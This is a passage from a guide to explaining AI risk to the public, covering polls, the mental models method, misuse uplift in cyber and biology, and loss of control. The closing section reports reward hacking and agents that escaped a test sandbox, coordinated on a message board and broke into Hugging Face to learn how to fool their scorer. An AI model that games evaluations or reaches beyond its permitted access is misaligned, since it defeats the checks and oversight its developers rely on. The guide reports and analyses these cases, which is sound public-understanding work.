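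The difference between the sexes is smaller. Eom and colleagues found that 51% of women and 45% of men saw AI as very or extremely risky for society.

All of these surveys are American, and opinion in Britain and Europe may differ. The party gap may depend on Trump's position, so there is little reason to expect it to take the same form there.

### Concern and salience

Asking people how worried they are about AI prompts them to think about it. An open question measures salience better. Gallup (2026), for example, asks "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets people give any answer.

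The results in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* are very different from the concern figures. In September 2026, 1% of Americans mentioned the advancement of computers or technology, the category closest to AI, while 30% mentioned the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. The technology figure was also 1% in August, and lower in May, June and July. Gallup dates the September survey to the first of the month, so it probably missed much of the reaction to the warnings that followed. Some worry about AI may also be counted in other categories, such as jobs, though only 1% mentioned jobs.

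AI became more important to voters during 2025, from a low base. In a January 2026 online-panel survey of 8,559 people, Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, but found that its importance had grown more than any other issue's over the previous year. By early June, 6% of the voters in Jain's poll placed AI among their top two issues. AI was still far from the top before the November midterms. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that an AP-NORC survey also put living costs well ahead of AI, while in a separate poll 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

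Jain's poll shows how weakly concern about AI can be connected to its salience as an issue. Although 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only about 2% of all voters both thought this and ranked AI among their top two issues. Those who expected extinction ranked AI that high at about the same rate as other voters.

These voters may not care, as the poll's headline says, but they may instead think extinction is far off or believe that no politician can prevent it. They may also have ticked "likely" without firmly believing it, since a survey answer commits them to nothing. A communicator would need a different message for each of these groups, but can't tell from the poll which voters belong to which.

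### Understanding and costs

Questions about concern also don't show whether people's worry is based on an understanding of AI. Quinnipiac's 73% may include both people who followed the summer's break-ins closely and people who are thinking of *The Terminator*. Worry is common among people with little direct experience of AI. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected AI to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 62% of those who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves. But in the Bryson Gillette survey, people who scored well on a test about AI's abilities were more worried about extinction than low scorers.

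Polls are also weak evidence of what people would give up for safety. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That wording at least mentions a downside, but most respondents would not expect a slowdown to hurt them, and many already wanted one. AP-NORC had people rate each government priority separately, so they could call human control, economic growth and competition with China all very important without choosing between them.

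People notice when AI raises their household's costs. In a poll that RealClearPolling summarised in February, 29% named higher electricity bills as their biggest concern about AI, ahead of job losses at 21%. Those bills are a downside of building AI, but slowing development would have downsides too. It could delay some of the scientific advances that CBS News found Americans optimistic about. To learn whether people would still support safety rules that delayed these advances, a pollster would have to state the delay in the question and ask people to choose.

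## Working out what the audience still needs to understand

People have more gaps in their knowledge of AI than one article or talk could fill, so a communicator has to decide which ones matter. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method for this about thirty years ago, and they and others have since used it for dozens of hazards, from radon to storm surges.

### The mental models method

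*Our Mental Models Approach* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2001) starts from the rule that communicators should tell people what they need to know but do not already know. Communicators often break this rule by asking technical experts what the public should hear, then passing the draft for approval to a committee that may know very little about the audience. When readers miss the point, the communicators may blame the readers.

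Experts are poor judges of what to include because they no longer notice the basics of their subject. Communicators tend to overestimate what most people know, according to the National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017). Experts also tend to think that more information is better. *Informing public perceptions about climate change* (Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin, 2017) describes long lists of ways to reduce emissions with no indication of which work best. Readers keep turning off the lights, which saves relatively little energy.

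Some older approaches made the different mistake of assuming, according to *The Pesticide Risk Beliefs Inventory*, that an audience knew nothing beforehand and needed only numbers. But people interpret a new fact using what they already believe. For example, engineers use "100-year flood" to mean a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year, while many listeners imagine one that arrives at fairly regular intervals.

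The method begins with the experts' account of how the harm arises. Researchers review the evidence, consult specialists and draw an influence diagram, in which boxes represent factors that affect the outcome and arrows show which factors help to predict others. A diagram for loss of control could start with the UN panel's three conditions (goal, capability and environment) and add training, testing and monitoring. On contested subjects, Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin want researchers to include experts with opposing views and keep their answers confidential. Both precautions suit AI because many of its experts work for AI companies.

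The diagram should cover only what is relevant to a decision the audience faces. This is easy for radon, because a homeowner can test the house and fix the problem. Few people can do anything at home about loss of control of AI. They mostly decide which policies to support and how far to believe a company's reassurances, so the diagram should focus on those decisions.

Next, researchers interview members of the audience for 30 to 90 minutes each. They begin with an open request, such as "Tell me all about the issue of climate change", and ask people to explain their answers, but don't correct them. Ten to fifteen interviews are usually enough, because later ones add few new ideas. A multiple-choice survey can't replace this step, since it detects only the misconceptions that researchers have already thought of. In the climate interviews, for example, people believed that anything good for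 the environment, including recycling, would help against climate change, which the researchers would probably not have thought to ask about.

Researchers then compare the experts' account with the public's. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Kara Morgan and Fischhoff, Issues in Science and Technology, 2023) describes how people in the radon study thought the gas contaminated a house for a long time, as toxic waste would. Anyone who believes this has little reason to test for radon. Sometimes the experts are missing information. In Kenya, food safety experts could not understand why farmers rejected a disinfectant dip for poultry carcasses, because they did not know that consumers feared the chemicals and avoided treated meat.

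A dozen interviews can show that a belief exists but not how common it is, so researchers follow them with a larger survey. They write the message only after the survey, covering the gaps in understanding that most affect people's decisions, preferably in words the interviewees used. Finally, they test the draft by asking readers to think aloud as they go through it, then run a randomised trial to find out whether people who received the message understand more than people who did not.

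### Two studies of how people reason about AI

Neither of two studies from 2026 goes through all these steps, but both help with the early ones.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The survey used 24 scenarios about an invented chatbot called Waso, so that opinions of ChatGPT would not affect the answers. The scenarios illustrated 12 ways generative AI fails, such as hallucination and malicious use, and eight experts checked whether each scenario fitted its label.

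Each participant saw one scenario. About half read only about an ordinary use, such as asking Waso for a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and had to say what could go wrong. The others also read what went wrong (the recipe contained nuts) and judged how likely this was in real life.

When participants had to think of a failure themselves, 27.8% of the answers mentioned poor output and 26.7% mentioned hallucination. They rarely mentioned malicious use or the way developers collect data. Yet participants who read about failures caused by users, including cheating on essays and malicious use, tended to rate these as more likely than other kinds. People seem to find misuse plausible once someone describes it.

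The wording may explain some of this, because most scenarios asked participants to imagine using Waso themselves, and few people imagine themselves as criminals. The sample was also unusual in that 93% used generative AI, so the study is a poor guide to the whole public but perhaps a better one to the informed audience.

Participants' ideas about harm depended heavily on the setting. Two scenarios illustrated the same failure, a lapse in common sense. When Waso gave a wrong answer for a trivia night, people thought of wasted time and false beliefs, but in the nut allergy scenario they thought of injury. Communicators therefore can't assume that people who know chatbots make mistakes will work out what a mistake could do inside a company's computer network.

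The study is of little help on the most serious dangers. None of the 12 failures involves an AI system acting against its developers' intentions, and the malicious-use scenarios are about conspiracy theories and a made-up train accident, not weapons or cyberattacks.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, took a broader approach. They used software to find recurring topics in 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million tweets. They also interviewed 44 people who worked in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 taking part both times. The interviews show which questions remain unsettled even among professionals, but they can't show what lay people believe.

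Three debates kept coming up. The first is about method, and whether AI follows rules that experts give it or develops abilities by learning from data. The second is about mind, and whether AI is more like a tool or a coworker. The third is about morality, chiefly whether to slow AI development or speed it up.

The debates about method and mind resemble the public's misconceptions. One interviewee, recalling an argument on an ethics committee, said that AI can't be evil "when it's just doing as it was told". He was talking about blame, but anyone who takes the phrase as a literal description of how models work will struggle to imagine a loss of control. But communicators should not overcorrect by suggesting that AI has a will of its own. A researcher at a leading AI company told the interviewers that these systems probably have no overarching goal.

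Anthis and colleagues also warn that people simplify complicated messages when they pass them on. A campaigner may say that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate it, but investors may hear only that it is coming. Sam Altman has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for slowing AI down, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This is one case, and the study did not measure how often such messages backfire, but it is a good reason to put a danger and its cause in the same sentence, where people are less likely to separate them.

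### Ranking the gaps

A misconception deserves attention if many people hold it and it badly distorts their view of a danger. The table below ranks four misconceptions on both counts. The shares of people who hold them come from the 2025 surveys by the Searchlight Institute and by Eom and colleagues. The distortion scores are illustrative and run from 0 (no effect) to 3 (makes the danger hard to imagine). A real project would take them from the expert panel and the interviews. The last column multiplies the share by the sum of the two scores.

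| Misconception | Share of adults | Distortion, misuse | Distortion, loss of control | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI looks answers up in a database | 45% | 1 | 3 | 180 |
| AI can only do what humans tell it to do | 42% | 0 | 3 | 126 |
| Programmers wrote down rules for how AI writes | 33% | 1 | 2 | 99 |
| "Hallucination" means that AI pictures images or has had too many questions | 39% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

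More people misunderstand hallucination than misunderstand the rules, but hallucination comes last because people can judge both dangers without knowing the term.

The database belief gets the highest score for loss of control because of what people can infer from it. A database holds entries that somebody put there, returns one when queried, does nothing between queries, and has no task to pursue. If an entry is dangerous, the owner deletes it. Someone who pictures AI this way and hears about the Anthropic model that found and used a password during a test will probably suspect a human hacker or an exaggerated story, because databases don't go looking for passwords.

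The story makes more sense to someone who knows that a model composes its output from learned patterns. When developers connect the model to a computer, that output can be a command. The computer runs the command and sends back the result, which the model uses to produce its next command, so an agent can take a series of steps that no person chose.

The same false belief interferes much less with an explanation of misuse. A criminal with access to a database of dangerous instructions is still frightening. The listener may wrongly think the company could just delete those entries, and may not realise that AI can carry out part of an attack as well as describe it. But they will understand the main point, that a malicious person has gained a powerful resource.

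Across all four rows, the misconceptions score 327 for loss of control and 78 for misuse. Correcting misconceptions about how AI works therefore mainly helps people understand loss of control. To understand misuse, they need other things, such as a reason to think about malicious users at all.

The order of the top three is not certain. If experts gave the database belief 2 for loss of control and 0 for misuse, its total would fall to 90, putting it third. Some people who agree that AI "can only do what humans tell them to do" may mean only that a chatbot waits for a question, which is often true. A short account of training and agents addresses all three, so a communicator doesn't have to choose between them.

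That account should go further than the correct answer in the Searchlight survey, because the idea that AI guesses the next words can, on its own, make AI sound too simple to be dangerous.

### What an informed non-expert needs to know

Six points seem essential. Someone who lacked any one of them would be likely to misjudge a danger or a proposed remedy.

- Developers train AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line. This lets people see why a company may not foresee what its own model will do, and why it can't find the faulty line and delete it.
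- Companies are deliberately building more autonomous systems. People who don't know this will judge a warning about agents by the chatbot they use today.
- Safety tests can miss dangerous behaviour. Someone who knows this can treat a passed test as useful evidence without taking it as proof of safety.
- Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. This matters most for misuse. It explains why a company can block a criminal from its own chatbot but not from a downloaded copy, and why some decisions have to come before release.
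- Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how soon one could happen. A reader who knows this can treat a 10% chance of extinction as one researcher's estimate, and won't take the disagreement itself as proof that there is nothing to worry about.
- Rules are limited, and many of the limits on companies are policies they wrote themselves. Someone who assumes that a government agency approves every model, as it would a new drug, will see little need for another law. The law differs between countries and changes quickly, so a communicator should check this point before each use.

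Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin note that leaving out scientific uncertainty can make a message seem exaggerated and undermine trust. There is therefore reason to include the point about disagreement, even though it may seem to weaken a warning.

Communicators can leave out much of what experts find interesting. Most readers don't need to know how many parameters a model has, which chips it runs on, what it scored on a benchmark or how researchers define AGI. Someone who thinks a trillion-parameter model has a million parameters will judge its dangers in much the same way as someone who knows the right number. Communicators can usually leave out the differences between the companies' chatbots too.

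It is harder to decide whether to cover the question of whether AI could have feelings. A sentence about it would be worth including if interviews showed that people still dismiss warnings because they think a very capable AI would need emotions.

The list is a first draft because it is based on surveys and reasoning, not on open interviews about loss of control. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff write in Issues in Science and Technology that such interviews almost always produce surprises. Interviewing ten or fifteen people who follow the news would be an inexpensive way to find what is missing from the list.

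### The deficit model objection

Critics of science communication often attack the "deficit model", the idea that people disagree with experts because they lack knowledge and that supplying it will persuade them. The Rita Allen Foundation, summarising the National Academies' report, says that more information is rarely enough to change people's minds when scientific findings conflict with their beliefs and values. If so, a communicator may carefully teach six points about AI without changing anyone's opinion.

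Besley and Yeo, in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think* (2026), argue that critics of the deficit model have overstated the evidence against it. That evidence shows a weak relationship between textbook science knowledge, such as whether the Earth goes round the Sun, and favourable attitudes to science. They find substantial evidence that other kinds of information can affect beliefs and feelings, including information about risks and benefits, what other people do, what individuals can achieve and whether a source is trustworthy. Even one-way communication can work if it is well designed.

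Their argument supports some of the six points more than others. Telling people that nobody can recall a downloaded model plainly informs them about a risk. The point that developers train AI systems is closer to a textbook fact, and a communicator who says only that should expect little change in anyone's attitude. It becomes useful when the communicator also explains that, as a result, a company can't simply delete a behaviour it dislikes.

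Some evidence suggests that beliefs about causes also matter. In *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)*, people's beliefs about what causes climate change predicted which policy they preferred for limiting it. This is a correlation, like the link between knowledge of AI and support for regulation in the Bryson Gillette survey, so people may be choosing the explanation that suits a policy they already like.

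The objection is weaker against someone who only wants to inform. The National Academies point out that people may understand the science, consider it and still act against it, which is a failure only if the aim was to persuade them. The mental models method also differs from the deficit model because it starts with what people already think and allows that the experts may have missed something.

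Warnings about AI are less likely to persuade people if they conflict with what those people value. They mostly don't now, since concern about AI and support for human control are common in both parties. That could change if views of AI become part of party identity. If the gap between the parties keeps growing, a clear explanation may still improve people's understanding but change fewer of their opinions.

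## Explaining misuse

About half of Americans fear people misusing AI more than they fear AI agents acting on their own, so few listeners will need persuading that misuse can happen. They are less likely to know how much AI adds to what criminals could already do with a search engine. A communicator can show this by describing the steps between wanting to do harm and doing it, and then saying which ones AI makes easier.

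### The chain

An explanation of misuse has to cover who wants to do harm, what stops them now, which of those obstacles AI lowers and which remain, and what safeguards do.

AI will probably change how attackers work more than who they are or what they want. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that advises on computer security, considers AI unlikely to change the goals of hostile groups. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency expects AI to help these groups work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. The likely attackers are still criminal gangs and hostile states.

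The obstacles people face depend on the harm they want to cause. Breaking into a company's network mostly takes skill and time, and AI can provide some of the skill and save some of the time. To make a biological weapon, a person also needs materials, equipment and hands-on experience, which a chatbot can't provide.

Warnings that leave out the obstacles an attacker still faces make an attack sound inevitable. If they also leave out safeguards, listeners don't learn what anyone could do about it. An AI company can refuse a request or close an account, but others can help stop an attack too. For instance, a software maker can fix a security hole, and a laboratory supplier can check who is ordering.

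### Uplift

Uplift is what AI adds beyond the tools people already have. Researchers usually measure it by giving one group AI and the internet and another only the internet, then comparing the results. A chatbot that repeats instructions from a library book provides little uplift, even if the instructions look alarming.

Some definitions of uplift don't compare AI with existing tools such as search engines. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) defines uplift as the ability of AI systems to do complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. An AI system could have that ability and still give an attacker little more than a search engine does, so a definition that includes the comparison is better for explaining risk.

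The invented numbers below show how uplift can shrink along the chain. In each case, 1,000 people attempt a harmful project that requires a plan and then practical work.

| Invented case | Work out a plan | Finish the practical work | Overall uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 100 | 10 | – |
| With AI, if the extra planners are as skilled as the others | 400 | 40 | 4 times |
| With AI, if only 1% of the extra planners can do the practical work | 400 | 13 | 1.3 times |

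In both of the lower rows, AI makes people four times as likely to produce a plan. But people who needed AI to write the plan may also be bad at the practical work, in which case few of them will finish. However, AI might also encourage more people to try. If the number of people attempting the project in the last case doubled to 2,000, 26 would finish it instead of 13.

Uplift for one group also doesn't raise the total risk by the same multiple. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical future laboratory trial in which AI made novices five times as successful with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Another invented example shows how both numbers could be right. Suppose the yearly chance of such an outbreak is 4 in 1,000, of which 1 comes from novices and 3 from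 other sources, such as accidents in professional laboratories. Multiplying the novices' share by five raises the total from 4 in 1,000 to 8 in 1,000.

### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are a good first example because the harm is already visible. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using agent software that security professionals had built to test defences. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the effects ranged from outages to attackers gaining control of systems.

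The agency said that the attackers exploited known weaknesses, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. But the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the software searches more thoroughly than human attackers and learns instantly from its failures. He quotes the agency as saying that the agents' tools offer "no new capability", but also that the software contributes to "an uplift in capability". These statements are compatible, just as a burglar who could try every door in a city in one night would be much more dangerous even if he knew no new way to pick a lock.

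AI has mainly reduced the time attackers need. Many weak systems used to be safe because nobody had taken the time to attack them. Up-to-date software and strict access controls still stop most attacks, and AI-assisted attacks are easy to detect because they generate so much activity. The NCSC warned that future tools may generate less.

A fair description of AI-assisted hacking would be "AI lets criminals exploit known security holes faster and more cheaply, and most organisations can close those holes." Saying "These attacks are nothing new" would be falsely reassuring, because the methods are old but attackers can now use them more often. "AI hackers can get into anything" exaggerates the threat.

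The growth in the number of attacks is harder to quantify. Reuters surveyed 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance firms for Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Most reported sharp increases in breaches in October, many of 30% to 100%. The Israeli firm Sygnia said it had turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year.

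But Rapid7, whose incident count was up 41%, said the number of severe incidents had stayed level, and Sophos and Huntress reported no increase in incidents from a year earlier. Many of these firms sell protection against attacks. They also compared October with different periods, and their totals don't separate out attacks that used AI. The survey is good evidence that many security firms were unusually busy, but it can't show how much of the increase AI caused.

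A named victim may be easier to picture than a percentage. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said a November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had used AI. British readers know the department because it pays their pensions and benefits.

Statements about attacks also go out of date quickly. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) said that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported much the same. Three weeks later, the NCSC said the rise had begun in September. A statement that attacks have not risen may therefore only reflect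 a delay in reporting.

An earlier NCSC assessment had partly anticipated the change, predicting that by 2027 AI tools would increase the number of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes.

### Biology

The evidence on whether AI helps people make biological weapons comes from experiments and is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. A randomly chosen 77 of them could use the leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus.

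Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, which means chance could easily explain it. But so few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Other results suggest that AI may have helped modestly. Participants with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

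The trial may overstate what AI can do for an attacker in some ways and understate it in others. The models' safety filters were switched off, so the public versions might have helped less. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. But the participants were beginners with four hours of training in using AI, and the models were from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

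One of the trial's researchers wrote in a post for the AI evaluation group METR (2026) that the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. He also pointed out that the trial tested only one kind of threat, and that people may later find better ways to use the same models.

Novices gained much more from AI when they worked only on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. This resembles the last row of the invented table, where AI helps a lot with planning and much less with finishing the work. The comparison is loose because answering test questions correctly isn't the same as writing a workable plan.

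Companies have since reported tests of stronger models, mostly on written plans. In a 2026 document published with its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a test with biologists with doctorates. They scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable. The result suggests that AI can help experts plan, but it doesn't show whether they would succeed in a laboratory. According to METR's post, trials with teams of experts would be substantially harder to run.

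Before releasing its model Beam, the AI company Reflection instead compared it with an existing model, Kimi K3. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether Beam would help a novice plan a biological weapon more than Kimi K3 would. The trial included no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

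Comparing a new model with an existing one is a fair way to judge what one release adds, but it can hide a gradual increase in the help attackers get. If four models in a row each helped an attacker 20% more than the one before, each increase would look small, but together they would roughly double the help available. The audience needs to know whether a company compared its model with the internet or with another AI model.

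Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* summarizes its own 2025 trial well. It dates the models to mid-2025, reports that AI gave no statistically significant advantage on the most demanding measure, and then describes the positive trend. A summary such as "AI doesn't help amateurs make viruses" would be falsely reassuring, because it treats an unclear result as proof of no effect. It would also be misleading to say "AI makes amateurs 40% better at making viruses", which is falsely alarming because it gives the middle estimate without the wide range around it.

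### Models that anyone can download

When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can check who is using it, look for signs of misuse and close accounts. It can also strengthen its filters if a new study shows that they are too weak. METR's post relies on this when it suggests that companies could run laboratory trials about twice a year instead of before every release. The post acknowledges that this argument fails for a model that the company can't withdraw.

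An open-weight model runs on the user's own computer. Its maker doesn't see the user's requests and has no account to close, and the user can retrain the model not to refuse. Similarly, a bank can freeze a customer's card but not the cash they have already withdrawn. After release, protection against misuse depends mostly on other people, including those who keep software up to date.

Attackers are already using open-weight models. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that older open-weight models could still be powerful hacking tools in the right hands. According to CyberScoop, he described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes of receiving very basic instructions. Communicators who discuss only the newest models would miss cases like this.

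Models with restricted access can be misused too. The NCSC said that attackers also bought access from illegal resellers, so a company's rules on who may use its model don't always work. Many people have good reasons to use open-weight models, including researchers who want to study them and organisations that want to keep their data private. The useful question about a new open-weight model is how much it would add to what attackers can already download.

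### Hazardous detail

An explanation of misuse should describe the consequences and defences concretely but leave out how to carry it out. Listeners can understand an attack on a hospital if they know that staff had to cancel operations and that a software update would have prevented it. They don't need to know which flaw the attackers used, what tool they chose or how they worded their instructions. Explanations of biological misuse should likewise leave out the names of pathogens, the materials and the order of the steps.

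When a detail is borderline, a speaker can ask whether listeners would understand the danger less well without it, and whether it would save an attacker any work. Martin's article on the NCSC's warning names several hacking tools, which is useful to security staff who have to recognise them, but the names would add nothing to a talk for the general public.

A page that collects scattered facts helps an attacker even if each fact is already public, because gathering them is part of the attacker's work. The same applies to a slide that shows a chatbot's dangerous answer as proof that its safeguards failed. The speaker can instead say that a tester got past the safeguards and explain what the company did next. A specialist should check any draft about weapons, because someone without training may not notice which detail matters.

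An explanation of misuse can be specific without describing the method. "Attackers could shut down a hospital's computers for a week, and backups kept offline would help it recover" is much clearer than "AI could enable catastrophic misuse" because people can picture it, and it doesn't explain how to carry out the attack.

### Common errors

- Some messages treat a capability as an event. On 1 December, the agency published NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). As KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains, two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. That shows what the models can do, whereas the November report was about attacks on real organisations.
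- Others cite a company's threshold without saying what it measures. "The model crossed the biology threshold" might mean that it could help a novice make a known weapon or help an expert design a new one. It might also mean only that the company couldn't rule this out.
- It is easy to quote the top of a range as if it were the typical figure. Kobie's article begins by saying that breaches had doubled, although many firms in the Reuters survey reported increases well below 100%.
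- A multiple means little without its starting point. "Five times as likely" could describe a rise from one in a million to five in a million, or from 10% to 50%.
- Studies of old models often turn into claims about AI in general. A communicator should give the date of the models as well as the date of the study, since Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 but tested models from the previous summer.

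### A model explanation

This version takes about a minute to read aloud:

Some people want to cause serious harm but often lack the skill, time or materials. AI can provide some of the skill and save them time. In autumn 2026, Britain's cybersecurity agency saw attackers use AI to break into computers faster and more cheaply. The methods were old, and good security could have stopped nearly all of them. Biological weapons are harder to make, because an attacker also needs materials and practical laboratory skill. In a 2025 trial, AI did not clearly help beginners finish difficult laboratory work, but newer models are more capable. When a company runs an AI model itself, it can block people who misuse it. It can't do that once people have downloaded the model, so it needs to test the model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

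## Explaining loss of control

A communicator explaining loss of control has to show why an AI system would do something harmful that nobody asked for. The explanation starts with how developers train these systems and ends with how hard it may be to correct a very capable one. Researchers have already observed the early steps, but the last is partly a forecast, and the communicator should tell listeners which is which.

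### From rewards to lost control

After a model has learned from text, developers improve it by trial and error. They set it tasks, score the results and adjust the model so that behavior that earned a high score becomes more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning, and it is standard practice. Its weakness is that a score only approximates what the developers want.

A system can therefore learn to score well in ways nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known case from about a decade ago, in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race. In a more recent case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software. The agent found a flaw in the test, copied the original software and received a high reward.

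An example with invented numbers shows how training can spread a shortcut. Suppose a model's honest attempts at hard tasks succeed 10% of the time. A shortcut always works, but the model uses it in only 1% of attempts. The developers reward every success, then adjust the model to use each method as often as it appeared among the rewarded attempts. Over three rounds, the shortcut's share of attempts rises from 1% to 9%, then 50%, then 91%. Real training is more gradual, and developers remove the shortcuts they find. But the shortcut in this example spreads without the model wanting anything. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in a similar way, without planning to, because the drug kills those that aren't resistant.

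Reward hacking is more dangerous in an agent than in a chatbot, because an agent can try thousands of steps while a chatbot gives one bad answer. *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) describes a real case in which an OpenAI model got round its restrictions and posted test results on a public website, although its instructions were to use an internal channel. Anthropic's Mythos model also escaped a test environment, but people had told it to try, so that case shows that it was able to escape, not that it disobeyed.

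Tests may miss such behaviour because successful cheating looks like completing the task properly. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often that testers could not confidently measure its real abilities. They noticed this cheating, but it is reasonable to infer that they would miss subtler attempts. If developers penalise only the shortcuts they find, training may leave the model with those that are harder to find.

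As AI systems become more capable, their errors could become even harder to notice and correct. OpenAI reports that reward hacks have become more complex as its models have improved. Many used to involve looking up answers on public websites, while some now exploit unknown software flaws. The rest of the argument goes beyond what anyone has observed. A much more capable system might use methods that no reviewer understands, keep them out of the records and act too fast for people to intervene. If it could also access important computer systems, people might be unable to regain control.

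More capable AI could also make supervision easier. Software can read an agent's records much faster than a person can, and OpenAI is training its models to stop when a task is impossible and report that it is. Much of the disagreement about loss of control is about whether these methods will improve as fast as the systems they supervise.

Communicators should say outright that the argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious or malicious, because a system without feelings can still send a harmful series of commands.

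### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant the agents to work without access to the open internet. To measure the models' full ability, it also ran them without many of the safeguards used in its public products.

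Agents in these tests reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to do. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an investigation by METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had shared information on an improvised message board and that 700 had joined the attack. Saying "an AI escaped" is misleading because each agent was a separate run of a model with its own task.

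Press accounts differ on who noticed what and when. The dates below come from the two companies' own reports.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test, but they advise that it need not stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, repairs it and resumes testing |
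| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 13–19 July | Agents break further into OpenAI's own research systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has stopped an attack by AI agents, without knowing whose they were |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
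| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |

*OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) correctly reports that OpenAI had detected the attack and contacted Hugging Face, but it leaves out the delay. Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion by 16 July, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI's technical report dates OpenAI's own alert to three days later. Before that alert, on 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

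METR and Redwood found that the agents' most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, though some were looking for solutions to particular tasks. The agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes within about four hours of setting up the message board, but they had inferred from the research paper about the test that the scorer would reject a code obtained by cheating. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) instead said the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions, and many reports repeated this.

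They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained the code, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

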